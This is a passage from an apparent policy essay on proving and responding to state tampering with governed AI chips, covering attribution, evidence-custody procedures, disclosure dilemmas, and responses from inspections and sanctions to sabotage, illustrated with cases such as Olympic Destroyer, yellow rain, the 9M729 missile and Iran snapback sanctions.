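The purpose of the alteration is probably the best clue to whether a third state or the custodian was responsible. A foreign service that wants to steal weights or sabotage a rival's chips gains little by removing the chips' restrictions. If the restrictions were removed and the custodian then used the chip for prohibited work, a foreign culprit is much less likely. If nobody used the new capability and an anonymous tip revealed the break, investigators should consider whether someone wanted to frame the custodian.

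**Planted evidence.** Malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Analysts found similarities to tools used by North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers. The clue that seemed strongest was a hidden record of the software used to build the program, which matched a record in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. The security firm Kaspersky then showed that the record didn't fit the rest of the program, which was built with newer software. The attackers had copied the record to mislead investigators. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Unlike the chip-smuggling defendants, they were officials of a state organ, so the charges also implicated Russia.

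A clue is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the others. Suppose investigators are 60% confident that the custodian's state was responsible. Evidence that is four times as likely if the state is guilty as if it is innocent would raise this to 86%. Evidence that a forger would be just as likely to leave should not change it. A foreign tool or a label in another language is easy to plant in a tray, but months of matching power use, repair notices and network traffic are much harder to fake, especially if other governments already hold copies of the records.

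The state may claim that outside hackers used a published firmware flaw. This denial deserves more attention than the others when only firmware was altered, because a single program could change thousands of chips overnight. A large number of identical changes would then be weak evidence that a small group wasn't responsible. Investigators should check whether chips with the same firmware in other countries also changed, and whether the attack was possible over a network. If it needed physical access, the custodian is again the most likely suspect. Evidence that the custodian had installed the manufacturer's fix on every chip except the altered ones would also count against it.

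## Proving the tampering to other governments

Inspectors who find an altered circuit may be certain of what they saw, but most other governments have only the inspectors' word for it. The accused state will give a different account, and the governments whose support is needed for a response will have to decide whom to believe. In the worked example, R, the chance that governments respond to tampering they have attributed, was only 0.5. It would probably be lower if only the accuser were convinced.

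### Why other governments may doubt the accuser

The accuser is sometimes the party with the best opportunity to fake the evidence. Take an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre. An American company designed it, certified its key and approved its firmware. If American inspectors report an alteration, China can reply that the chip left the factory that way, that Nvidia signed the malicious firmware, or that the inspectors swapped the chip after taking it out of the rack. Examining the circuit more closely won't refute any of these claims, because the dispute is about who had access to the chip earlier.

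Few governments could settle the dispute themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that the United States has vast analytical organisations to monitor its agreements, while many countries must rely on the bodies that implement them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which each party can verify compliance to its own satisfaction, with special support for independent verification by the United States and China. That may be the only arrangement the two countries would accept. But if they disagreed about whether a chip had been tampered with, a government without a suitable laboratory would have little basis other than its alliances for deciding which to believe.

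### When the proof helps the next attacker

The accuser may also have good reason to withhold its best evidence, because explaining how it recognised the altered chips can teach the attacker to avoid leaving the same marks. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government would benefit from exposing a violation (the "incrimination benefit") but others could use the information to harm that government (the "adaptation cost"). Leaving out the sensitive details reduces this harm but also makes the accusation less credible, since governments have reasons to lie.

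During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned from the photographs what Germany could see, and were able to return, destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

The worked example shows roughly when publishing is worthwhile. Suppose publication persuades enough governments to raise R from 0.5 to 0.8, but attackers adapt, so that inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine. The chance of finding the tampering then falls to 78%, as calculated earlier, but the overall chance of punishment still rises from 0.285 to about 0.37. If inspectors could recognise only one altered chip in ten, the overall chance of punishment would fall to 0.12. Publishing raises that chance only if inspectors can still recognise more than about three in ten. An accuser with several independent ways of recognising tampering can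 therefore reveal one of them, but should be much more careful if it has only one.

Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation with a "confidentiality system". A government gives the sensitive details only to the organisation, whose experts check them and publish a conclusion. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia protected such details with closed hearings, and it also used intelligence to find other evidence. The United States then shared intelligence that helped the tribunal indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information.

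For chips, the organisation could test a secret detection method without revealing it. It would prepare some altered and some untouched chips, ask the accuser to tell them apart, and publish the error rate. Other governments would then know how reliable the method is. They would still have to trust the organisation to choose realistic alterations and to keep the secret.

Some evidence suggests that such protection encourages governments to share what they know. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, found that strengthening the IAEA's ability to protect intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. But it also gave influence to the states with intelligence, because they could choose which violations to report. An American agency might pass on evidence against China and keep quiet about an ally. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*,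 thinks sharing is risky for intelligence agencies and inspectors but critical to effective verification.

A government may also keep a violation secret for reasons other than protecting its sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations often weakens international rules, because it reveals how common violations are and makes them look more threatening. States that learn chip tampering is widespread might conclude that it would be foolish to keep complying. Governments that want to preserve an agreement therefore have a motive to hide some evidence, but hiding it makes their other accusations look selective.

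### The Supermicro implants

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips on Supermicro server boards, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. It based the story on 17 interviews with government and company insiders, according to Dark Reading's *Bloomberg Hardware Hacking Story Faces Fierce Backlash From Apple & DHS*. Bloomberg also printed a picture of the alleged implant, which was about 1 by 2 mm and had six pins, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* found that the reports gave little technical detail.

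Many people looked for a compromised board, but seven months later nobody had independently found one, according to Hackaday's *What Happened with Supermicro* (2019). The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its boards, including the type in the article, and found no malicious hardware. But Supermicro had commissioned the test, and a clean sample can't rule out implants in a few boards meant for particular customers. The company asked customers to appreciate "the difficulty of proving that something did not happen", according to ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions*.

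Bloomberg never retracted the story and in February 2021 published a longer one that described alleged federal investigations. The National Security Agency responded that it "cannot confirm that this incident" ever occurred, according to Supermicro (2021). In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) objected to the anonymous and second-hand sources and asked why no spy chip had turned up in public.

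The failure to produce a tampered board hurt the accusation more than the denials did. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2018) found the attack plausible but argued that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph would have appeared by then. By the same reasoning, anyone who accuses a state of altering 1,000 accelerators should be able to produce several of them.

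However, outsiders can't buy a chip from the accused state's data centre the way anyone could buy a Supermicro board and look for an implant. If the state won't admit inspectors, the lack of a specimen is only weak evidence of its innocence. The alleged victims in Bloomberg's story also had the boards in their own buildings and denied the attack, whereas the main suspect holds the altered accelerator.

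### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies for use against resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia, and of using them itself in Afghanistan. The evidence included interviews with refugees, statements by defectors, classified intelligence, and leaves with yellow spots in which laboratories had reported finding the toxins. Many refugees, most of them Hmong from Laos, said the substance had fallen from aircraft like rain.

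*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how other laboratories undermined the US case against the Soviet Union. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Investigators in Australia, Thailand and Canada independently found the same, and defence laboratories in the United States, France and Sweden confirmed it. In all, they examined at least 100 samples, and all were mainly pollen. US analysts said the Soviet Union had added the pollen to help the toxins stay in the lungs, and one called the result a "very clever, clever mixture".

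That explanation did not fit well with later findings. The pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. In 1984 Meselson and two bee experts watched wild honeybees in Thailand shower an acre or more with yellow faeces. The bees flew too high for people on the ground to see them easily. Refugees who said they had witnessed chemical attacks identified spots of bee faeces as the poison.

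The United States never withdrew the charge. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, called the affair a persisting mystery. Meselson and Robinson consider the allegation discredited and blame unreliable interviews and laboratory work, the withholding of contrary evidence and a lack of independent review. The pollen findings rule out the yellow spots as evidence. They have less bearing on the accounts of the minority of refugees who described other substances, though Meselson and Robinson think disease and ordinary munitions could explain those accounts.

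It would have helped to compare the samples with ordinary leaves from places without a reported attack. It would also have helped if the analysts had written down in advance what a weapon should look like, because they would then have found it harder to reinterpret the pollen as part of the weapon once it was raised as an objection. For chips, the equivalent precautions are to keep untouched chips for comparison and to set a definition of tampering that nobody can change after seeing the results.

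Chain of custody should be much easier to prove for chips than it was for the yellow powder. Refugees carried the leaf samples out of a war zone, so nobody could prove where they came from, while an accelerator has a serial number and a registered location. But the powder was much easier to test independently, because laboratories in several countries could examine many small samples. Each altered accelerator is a single expensive object that a laboratory may have to destroy in order to examine it.

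### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing such a missile, but it did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. In November 2018 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained the reasoning behind the accusation. Russia had flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It had then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile of prohibited range.

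Coats did not publish the tracking data. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and the treaty had no international inspectorate to vet the evidence in confidence. The accusation still persuaded the NATO allies, the audience that mattered most to Washington. The Netherlands said its own intelligence confirmed the violation, and in December 2018 the allies jointly concluded that Russia had broken the treaty. Russia denied it. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister and said the missile's range was 480 km, which observers could not check by looking at the canister. The treaty ended that August, after the United States withdrew.

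This looks like a disclosure dilemma that the United States partly solved by sharing intelligence with its allies. Doing so took more than four years, and the governments it persuaded already trusted the United States and could sometimes check the claim themselves. A private briefing about altered chips might also persuade allies, but probably not a country with close ties to both sides.

Missile flights are also easier to observe from outside than laboratory work, so the allies of a state that accuses another of chip tampering are less likely to have independent intelligence. But altered chips can be better physical evidence than the displayed canister was, because inspectors who have the chip can test whether the restriction still works instead of relying on what the accused state chooses to show.

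### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

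Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. It could point to its reputation and its commercial interest in being honest, but outsiders couldn't check the denial against the H20's design, which is proprietary. No neutral body examined the chip publicly at the time. Within weeks, according to press reports, Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20. The regulator didn't need to persuade other governments, because China could discourage purchases on its own.

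This case is only loosely comparable to tampering by a custodian, which would be present just in the altered chips. China questioned the manufacturer, and a backdoor in the design would be present in every H20. Chinese laboratories could have published a method for finding it, and any laboratory with an H20 could have repeated the test.

The case is still a warning, because the regulator's suspicion came partly from proposals for governed chips. A manufacturer of governed chips could not deny that they contain a mechanism for monitoring or control, so it would have to show that the mechanism does only what everyone agreed to. Otherwise a state caught tampering could claim that it had opened the chips to look for a backdoor, and others would be inclined to believe it.

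### A procedure for the evidence

A fair procedure has to leave the accused state with few plausible complaints about how the inspectors handled the chips. It would begin as soon as they select a suspect chip, before the laboratory stage of the first investigation:

1. **Joint sealing.** After photographing the tray, inspectors and the custodian each put their own seal on its container. Neither side can then open it without breaking the other's seal.
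2. **A custody record.** Everyone who receives the container signs for it, checks both seals and notes the time. Both governments and the inspecting body keep copies of the record, in an append-only log.
3. **Comparison chips.** The organisers add untouched chips of the same model and batch. The two sides should have chosen and sealed these when the batch was new, since the accused could dismiss chips from the accuser's own stock.
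4. **Blind examination.** Several laboratories receive suspect and comparison chips under code numbers, without learning which are which. Each side nominates some laboratories, and both agree on at least one in a third country.
5. **Fixed criteria.** Before anyone opens a container, the parties have already agreed on what counts as tampering, how many laboratories must find it and what happens if they disagree.

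Comparison chips also reduce the need for trade secrets. A laboratory can look for differences between images of a suspect chip and an untouched one without having Nvidia's design files. It may still need the manufacturer's help to understand what a difference does.

Not telling the laboratory which chips are suspect protects against wishful interpretation. If it receives three altered chips and nine untouched ones, and knows only that three are altered, it has a 1 in 220 chance of picking the right three by luck. But this blinding is hard to maintain if the suspect chips are visibly more worn, so the comparison chips should have spent a similar time in running servers, under seal.

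The closest model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may keep portions of the samples or take duplicates. At least two designated laboratories must carry out any off-site analysis. To be designated, laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests, and the OPCW also sends them control samples. Chip laboratories could qualify in the same way, by finding alterations that the organisers had made to some test specimens and clearing the untouched ones.

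The OPCW's work on the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, shows the uses and limits of such a procedure. Designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the OPCW did not say who had made it. The OPCW kept the chemical's name out of its public summary and gave the full report to member states, much as Carnegie and Carson recommend. More than 20 countries had expelled Russian diplomats before the report appeared, so Britain's allies had not waited for independent proof.

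Russia was not persuaded. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample prepared by its own laboratory. An accused state could exploit comparison chips in the same way, by leaking that a laboratory had found a control chip clean and claiming that the chip was one of those said to be altered. The organisers can guard against this by giving every party a hash of the list of code numbers before the examination and publishing the list afterwards. The parties could then check that the organisers had not changed which chips were listed as controls.

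### A chip cannot be split

Two laboratories that analyse portions of a well-mixed chemical sample should get the same result, so if they disagree, one of them has probably made an error. A chip can't be divided in this way. To examine its lower layers, a laboratory may have to grind away the upper ones, and a second laboratory then can't examine those. If the laboratories receive different chips and disagree, one may have made a mistake, or the attacker may have altered only one of the chips.

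The first answer is to finish all the non-destructive tests before destroying any part of the chip. Laboratories can pass the same chip around to photograph it, X-ray it and measure how it responds. One laboratory can then do the destructive tests while specialists from both sides watch and keep copies of every image. If they later disagree about what an image shows, they will have to rely on those copies, because a layer can't be imaged again after it is destroyed.

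The second answer is to collect more altered chips. Suppose each of three laboratories recognises 90% of the altered chips it receives. If each receives one altered chip, all three will report tampering about 73% of the time. If each receives three and reports tampering when it recognises at least two, all three will report it about 92% of the time.

That takes nine altered chips, but the original sample of 300 contains only about three. If 1% of the fleet has been altered, inspectors who recognise every altered chip would need to examine roughly 1,440 chips to have a 95% chance of collecting nine. Collecting a few more would be sensible, so that the accused state can test some in its own laboratory and the inspecting body can keep some unopened for a later dispute.

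A state that altered only 20 chips would be very hard to convict under this procedure, so governments should require evidence from several laboratories and several chips only when the penalties would be severe.

### Answering the charge of planted evidence

Careful handling after an inspection doesn't help if the accuser planted the alteration earlier. Petrie and colleagues want the design of their guarantee processor to be fully open and the supply chain to be monitored to the satisfaction of all relevant parties. These measures would have to be in place years before any accusation.

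An open design lets every party check that the mechanism contains no hidden function, an assurance Nvidia couldn't give about the H20. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne warn that spreading the mechanism throughout an accelerator makes it harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest putting it in dedicated blocks whose design can be public while the rest of the chip stays proprietary. A sceptical government would still have to make sure that the proprietary part can't interfere with the open part.

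Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. To show that, both sides would have to watch production and take random chips apart. A small sample could be enough to catch an accuser who plants altered chips at the factory, hoping that inspectors will find them later. If the accuser plants only three among 100,000 chips, a later random inspection of 300 has less than a 1% chance of including any of them. To expect three in that inspection, the accuser has to plant about 1,000. A joint examination of 300 finished chips at the factory would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, if the examiners can recognise the alteration.

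This argument depends on two conditions. The chips must travel from the factory to the data centre under joint seals, or the accuser could plant altered ones on the way. Neither side may control which chips the inspectors draw. If an intelligence tip leads inspectors to a particular rack, three planted chips are enough to fake the evidence. A tip is a good reason to inspect a site, but other governments should find the case more convincing if a random draw also turns up altered chips elsewhere.

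To guard against malicious firmware, Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update only if enough pre-specified parties have approved it. With five parties and a threshold of three, neither the manufacturer nor any one government could install firmware alone, so an accused state could not credibly blame a secret American update. Two parties also couldn't block a security fix, whereas if every party had to agree, a state that had found a useful flaw could veto the repair. The parties could also share control of the manufacturer's key for certifying new devices, but each chip still needs its own signing key, and shared approval doesn't stop a laboratory from extracting that key.

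| What the accused state may claim | What would answer it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The chip arrived already altered | Joint sampling at the factory and joint seals in transit | A few planted chips, or an alteration the examiners missed |
| The manufacturer approved malicious firmware | Open code and approval by several parties | A flaw that every reviewer overlooked |
| The inspectors swapped or altered the chip | Two seals, photographs and a shared custody record | Whether someone defeated the other side's seal |
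| The laboratories favour the accuser | Blind examination by laboratories from both sides and a third country | A state that rejects every unfavourable result |
| Nobody can check a secret detection method | Confidential tests by an international organisation | Whether other governments trust that organisation |

A neutral site could make some of these questions easier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a data centre that the parties verify together and use for privacy-preserving computations, alongside simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres. Harack and colleagues think such a scheme could work within a few years, given serious effort. The most sensitive equipment would sit in a building that no single party controls. The shared site would not remove the dispute over altered chips in a state's own data centres, where most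 of the computing would still take place.

None of the accelerators now in service has an open guarantee processor or firmware keys shared between rival states, and it is too late to supervise their manufacture. An accusation in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on joint sealing, comparison chips and independent laboratories. Governments could agree on all three without a new chip, but they would have to do so before any accusation arose.

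## Choosing a response that a state will expect to be carried out

A convincing case against a state won't deter it if it expects no response. The worked example used a guess of 0.5 for R, the chance of a response. A state thinking about tampering will make its own guess, based on what the other governments could do, who would have to agree, and how much the response would hurt those governments.

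### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé worked on this problem while states were negotiating a nuclear test ban. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection might not deter a violator unless the violator feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. A year later, he asked "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes his warning that a violator may think it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

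Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he doubted that governments would keep them up. He also distinguished punitive measures from restorative ones, which return the injured country to where it would have been without the agreement. A violator that faces only restorative measures risks very little, and Iklé summed up its view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Confiscating the altered chips has the same weakness, because the chips are worth far less than the loss needed to deter the state.

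A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. It usually also harms the side that imposes it, so Iklé thought governments had to show in advance that they would accept that harm.

Looking back after forty years, Roberts found that governments had gained many more tools for dealing with violations, but that agreements with many members had created a new problem. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. A country without a large AI industry may likewise see no reason to give up trade over a thousand altered chips on another continent.

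A slow response can still achieve something. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines four cases, including the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States discovered the radar in 1983 and later said it would sign no new strategic arms treaty while the violation continued. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Six years was tolerable for an unfinished radar but would be far too long for a training run.

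### From more inspections to sabotage

The table lists the main responses in order of severity, with the evidence that governments should reasonably want before using each.

| Response | Evidence needed | Speed | Who else it harms | Chips the state already holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections | An unexplained alarm or missing chip | Days, if the agreement already grants access | Honest operators, slightly | Keep working |
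| Revoked attestation keys | A confirmed break, or strong signs that someone copied a key | Hours | Customers who rely on those chips' reports | Keep working, but nobody accepts their reports |
| Withheld firmware and support | Confirmed breaks at one custodian | Months | Users left with unrepaired security flaws | Keep working, unless they need a regular update or licence |
| Halted chip supply | Many breaks, with evidence of state involvement | At once for new deliveries, a year or more for total computing power | Chipmakers and their other customers | Keep working |
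| Financial and trade sanctions | Evidence of state involvement that convinces other governments | Weeks to impose, often years to hurt | The public and trading partners | Keep working |
| Sabotage | Near certainty about the culprit and about a grave danger | Hours or days, once prepared | Civilians, and anyone drawn into a wider conflict | May stop |

Revoking a key is the easiest of these to justify, because a signature that someone can forge is already worthless. Withholding firmware updates would leave chips running old firmware with known flaws, which would help thieves steal model weights and help the custodian alter more chips. It seems better to keep supplying security fixes but withhold spare parts and performance improvements.

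Most of these responses leave a state free to use the chips it has. If the chips need a current licence to run, refusing to renew the licences would stop 99,000 of them, worth about $3 billion, but not the 1,000 altered chips, which no longer obey the mechanism. No ally would have to agree. However, the state would then have a strong reason to break open its other chips, and potential buyers would worry about who controlled the licences. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls remote disabling an enormous transfer of power to the United States. He compares it with the F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but depends on American maintenance and software updates. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, discuss off-switches under joint control, which would ease buyers' worry but could also let the accused state block their use.

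Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the most severe response. They expect rivals to disrupt any project that seems about to produce superintelligence, first through covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and say they are describing such attacks rather than advocating them.

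In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM works by preemption and doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution. In the terms used here, sabotage mainly reduces the state's gain, G, and adds little to its loss, L, so Iklé's objection to restorative measures applies to it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make nearly the same point. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting a project voluntarily as by losing it to an attack, so it may as well try to complete the project.

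Sabotage also undermines tamper evidence. A foreign service that secretly damages governed chips leaves the marks that inspectors are looking for, which makes the custodian's later denials more believable. Sabotage may not stay useful either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that building such protection takes time and money away from research and would itself warn rivals. That may slow a state down, but once the protection is in place, its rivals would still have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

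### Automatic and discretionary responses

Governments can decide on a response after each violation or agree beforehand that a certain finding will trigger it. Agreeing beforehand makes the threat more believable. If it raised R from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss needed to deter the state would fall from 4.3 to about 2.4 times its gain, even if the chance of wrongful punishment rose in the same proportion. The advantage would disappear only if an innocent state's chance of being punished rose above about 28%.

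Discretion lets governments correct a mistaken finding, but it also lets them put off a response that has become inconvenient. US media reported that Donald Trump had delayed tougher chip limits before he travelled to China in November 2026. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. His administration did announce one new chip rule that week, but a state that has tampered with chips could still reasonably hope that a summit would delay the response.

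It makes sense to automate the responses that are easy to reverse. A confirmed break could immediately trigger more inspections and the revocation of keys. A halt in chip supply could follow after 30 days unless the parties voted to stop it, which would give an innocent state time to clear its name. Broad sanctions and the use of force should remain political decisions, because the parties cannot judge years in advance whether they will be worth the danger. The agreement should also specify how a state can get the measures lifted, or the state will have little reason to hand over the remaining altered chips.

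### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The Security Council used a delayed trigger of this kind in its 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear deal. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but under the "snapback" procedure, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not keep the sanctions from returning without the consent of the other permanent members.

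France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback process in August 2025. The Council voted down an extension of the sanctions relief on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. The procedure produced a decision on time despite the objections of two permanent members.

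Russia and China dispute that the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 was valid. The United States had abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Russia says the three European governments in the deal had broken it too, so none of them could invoke its penalties. Russia and China also maintain that the sanctions ended for good when the UN resolution endorsing the deal reached its planned expiry date on 18 October 2025. The Western governments answer that the sanctions had already returned by then.

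The procedure didn't settle who would run the sanctions afterwards. The Council revived the supervising committee, but its members couldn't agree on a chair and never approved the experts meant to monitor compliance. The committee was already unable to do any work when Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. One option, reported in The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), is for France, Germany, Britain and the United States to set up their own monitoring team, as happened after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea.

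An agreement on chips could avoid some of these problems by naming the investigators in advance and keeping them in office until the parties agree on successors. It should also rely where possible on actions that the responding governments control. For example, a manufacturer can stop deliveries even if a committee has no chair.

The threat of snapback didn't keep Iran within the limits either, though it was never fairly tested. The United States reimposed its own sanctions in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, when compliance no longer protected it from American sanctions. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme, but inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck the nuclear sites in June 2025.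 The last known stock included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Bombing a data centre could similarly leave inspectors unable to tell where the surviving chips had gone.

### What studies of sanctions measure

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, they counted 40 successes in 115 cases, or about a third. Robert Pape reexamined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five, or about 4% of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force. He argued that in most of the rest, the target had never conceded or the case was really a trade dispute.

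Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Hufbauer and his co-authors counted sanctions as successful if they contributed to a good outcome, even alongside other pressure. Pape counted them only if the target gave in to most of the demands and nothing else explained it better. Pape's standard is the right one for judging whether sanctions can replace force, but it may be too strict for judging deterrence, because sanctions that fail to reverse one violation can still be painful enough to discourage the next.

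Both estimates also count only sanctions that were imposed, so they miss the governments that gave in to the threat. Suppose 100 governments face a believable threat of sanctions and 70 give in. Sanctions are then imposed on the 30 most stubborn, and three of those give in. A study of imposed sanctions would report a 10% success rate, although 73 of the 100 gave in. Daniel Drezner made this argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) and found that targets conceded more when disputes ended at the threat stage.

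North Korea shows why such cases are hard to count. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in moving the country's leaders in the 1990s. Yet the UN sanctions Washington sought in 1994 never came into force. North Korea froze its plutonium production that year but tested a bomb in 2006. Researchers also can't easily distinguish a government deterred by a threat from one that never meant to cheat. Threats therefore probably succeed more often than studies of imposed sanctions suggest, but nobody can say how much more often for AI chips, where no government has yet tried such a threat.

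### Why a state might cheat anyway

A state that thinks its survival depends on advanced AI may value the compute above any penalty. A penalty of lost compute partly solves this, because the more the state values the compute it stole, the more the penalty hurts it. On the earlier figures, tampering with 1,000 chips would stop being worthwhile if the state expected to lose about 4,300 comparable chips that it couldn't replace, whether it valued each at $30,000 or $300,000. This wouldn't deter a state that believes the race will be over within a year, because it would gladly give up next year's chips for a model it can finish this year. Hendrycks and Khoja say that resistance to a series of escalating responses would at least slow such a state and reveal its intentions, which would be useful even though deterrence had already failed.

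Making its own chips would free a state from a supplier's threats. Scher and colleagues therefore propose controlling the inputs for chipmaking as well as the chips, backed by sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of dangerous projects. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the Netherlands would have to agree to restrict them. China is already barred from buying these machines, so threatening it with another ban would add nothing. Each time a state withholds chips as punishment, it also gives customers a reason to find another supplier. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* predicts that American controls built into chips will help firms in Europe and Israel that can present themselves as neutral.

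A patient state could keep each violation too small to provoke a response, for instance by having 20 companies alter ten chips each. The agreement can counter this by adding up confirmed breaks across all of a state's custodians and over several years, but wrongful findings would add up too. If there is one every five years, as in the earlier example, an innocent state would have a 26% chance of collecting at least two in five years and about a 2% chance of collecting at least four. A limit of four would therefore be much fairer than a limit of two, but a careful state would try to stay at three. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer some ambiguity about where the line is, and point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. Ambiguity makes it riskier to stay just below the limit, but an automatic response needs a clear limit. The agreement could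 publish a limit for automatic measures and warn that governments may act sooner.

The accused state can also retaliate. In 2025 China answered American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, which foreign manufacturers depend on. An accused state could also expel the inspectors, which would end the supply of evidence. Governments can reduce the danger from export restrictions by building stockpiles and finding alternative suppliers before a dispute, which would be the kind of visible preparation Iklé had in mind. They can't prevent an expulsion, so they can only agree beforehand that it will have the same consequences as a proven violation.

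### How much leverage chip supply gives Washington

A supplier can threaten to withhold only what it would otherwise deliver, and the United States already withholds its best chips from China. In November 2026 Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The rule announced on 16 November is also meant to keep Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in third countries. According to Head Topics, it requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Because the rule already imposes these restrictions, Washington can no longer threaten to impose them in response to an attack.

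China also has other sources of chips. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into the country in 2024, enough for 10% of its training capacity, with higher estimates reaching 40%. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Chinese firms also make their own accelerators, and the authorities have advised avoiding the H20, which suggests that they will accept some loss of computing power to become less dependent on foreign chips.

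The threat of a supply cut therefore gives the United States only modest leverage over China at the end of 2026. That leverage would grow if the United States sold China governed chips on condition that inspectors could examine them. If China were buying 100,000 a year, cancelling 16 days of deliveries would deprive it of more than 4,300 chips. This assumes that China couldn't get equivalent chips elsewhere. It also assumes that China would buy chips containing an American-approved mechanism, which is doubtful given its reaction to the H20. The United States would also have to accept that the sales would strengthen a rival for as long as China complied.

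Countries that still depend on American chips and have no large chip industry are easier to influence. A supply cut would be a serious threat to a data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, and probably to its government.

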